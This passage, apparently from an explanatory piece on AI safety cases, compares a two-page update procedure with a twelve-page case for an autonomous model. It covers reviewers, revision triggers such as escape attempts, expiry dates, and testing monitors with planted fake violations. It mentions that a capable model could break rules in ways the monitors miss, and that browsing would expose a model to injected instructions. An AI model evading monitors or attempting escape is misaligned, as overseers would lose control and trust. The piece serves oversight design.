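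| Length | Two pages, attached to the original case | Twelve pages, with the evidence in separate files |
| Reviewers | One safety engineer from another team | The security team, an internal red team and an outside evaluator, with 14 days to object |
| Who approves | The owner of the original case | An executive who doesn't run the research team, after replying in writing to the main objections |
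| Triggers for revision | A new tool, a jailbreak that works repeatedly, or a drop in the filters' weekly score | Any escape attempt, an hour without full monitoring, a new permission, a new team of users, or further training |
| Expiry | The same date as the original case | 30 days, after which access ends unless the executive renews it |

The reviewers of the spreadsheet update should compare it with the model in the original case, not with last month's version. If each update could be 4% more capable than the one before, ten updates could add up to a 48% increase without any of them seeming important. The update also keeps the original expiry date, because otherwise a company that shipped something every month could extend an old case indefinitely.

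The autonomous model's case does not claim that the model has good intentions. The company should put any alignment test results in the evidence files, but the argument would still work if those tests were misleading. It depends on containment, monitoring and the ability to undo damage, which staff can check directly. For example, they could plant 50 fake violations and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 50, reviewers could be 95% confident that they catch at least 94% of similar violations. That estimate might not apply to a capable model that breaks the rules in a way nobody thought to imitate.

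Twelve pages is enough because the scope is narrow. The company gives the model to fifteen engineers on one computing cluster, with no access to customer data or to the training data for future models. A case for the whole company would need more claims and much more evidence. The small group also makes the 30-day expiry manageable, because fifteen people can go back to their old tools if the renewal is late. If 2,000 people depended on the model, executives would be under heavy pressure to renew the case without reading it.

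At renewal, the company would have a month of records from real use, which are better evidence than most tests it could run beforehand. It might then extend the case to 90 days, allow a second team to use the model, or withdraw the case if it found that staff had been approving the model's requests for new permissions without looking at them.

The weakest point of this plan is that someone has to decide which changes are "minor". A product team has an incentive to describe its change that way, and some changes that seem minor are not. Letting the chat model browse the web might take an engineer one afternoon, but it would expose the model to strangers' instructions and let it act outside the company. The safety engineer should therefore decide which procedure applies, and any new tool, permission or group of users should automatically rule out the two-page version.
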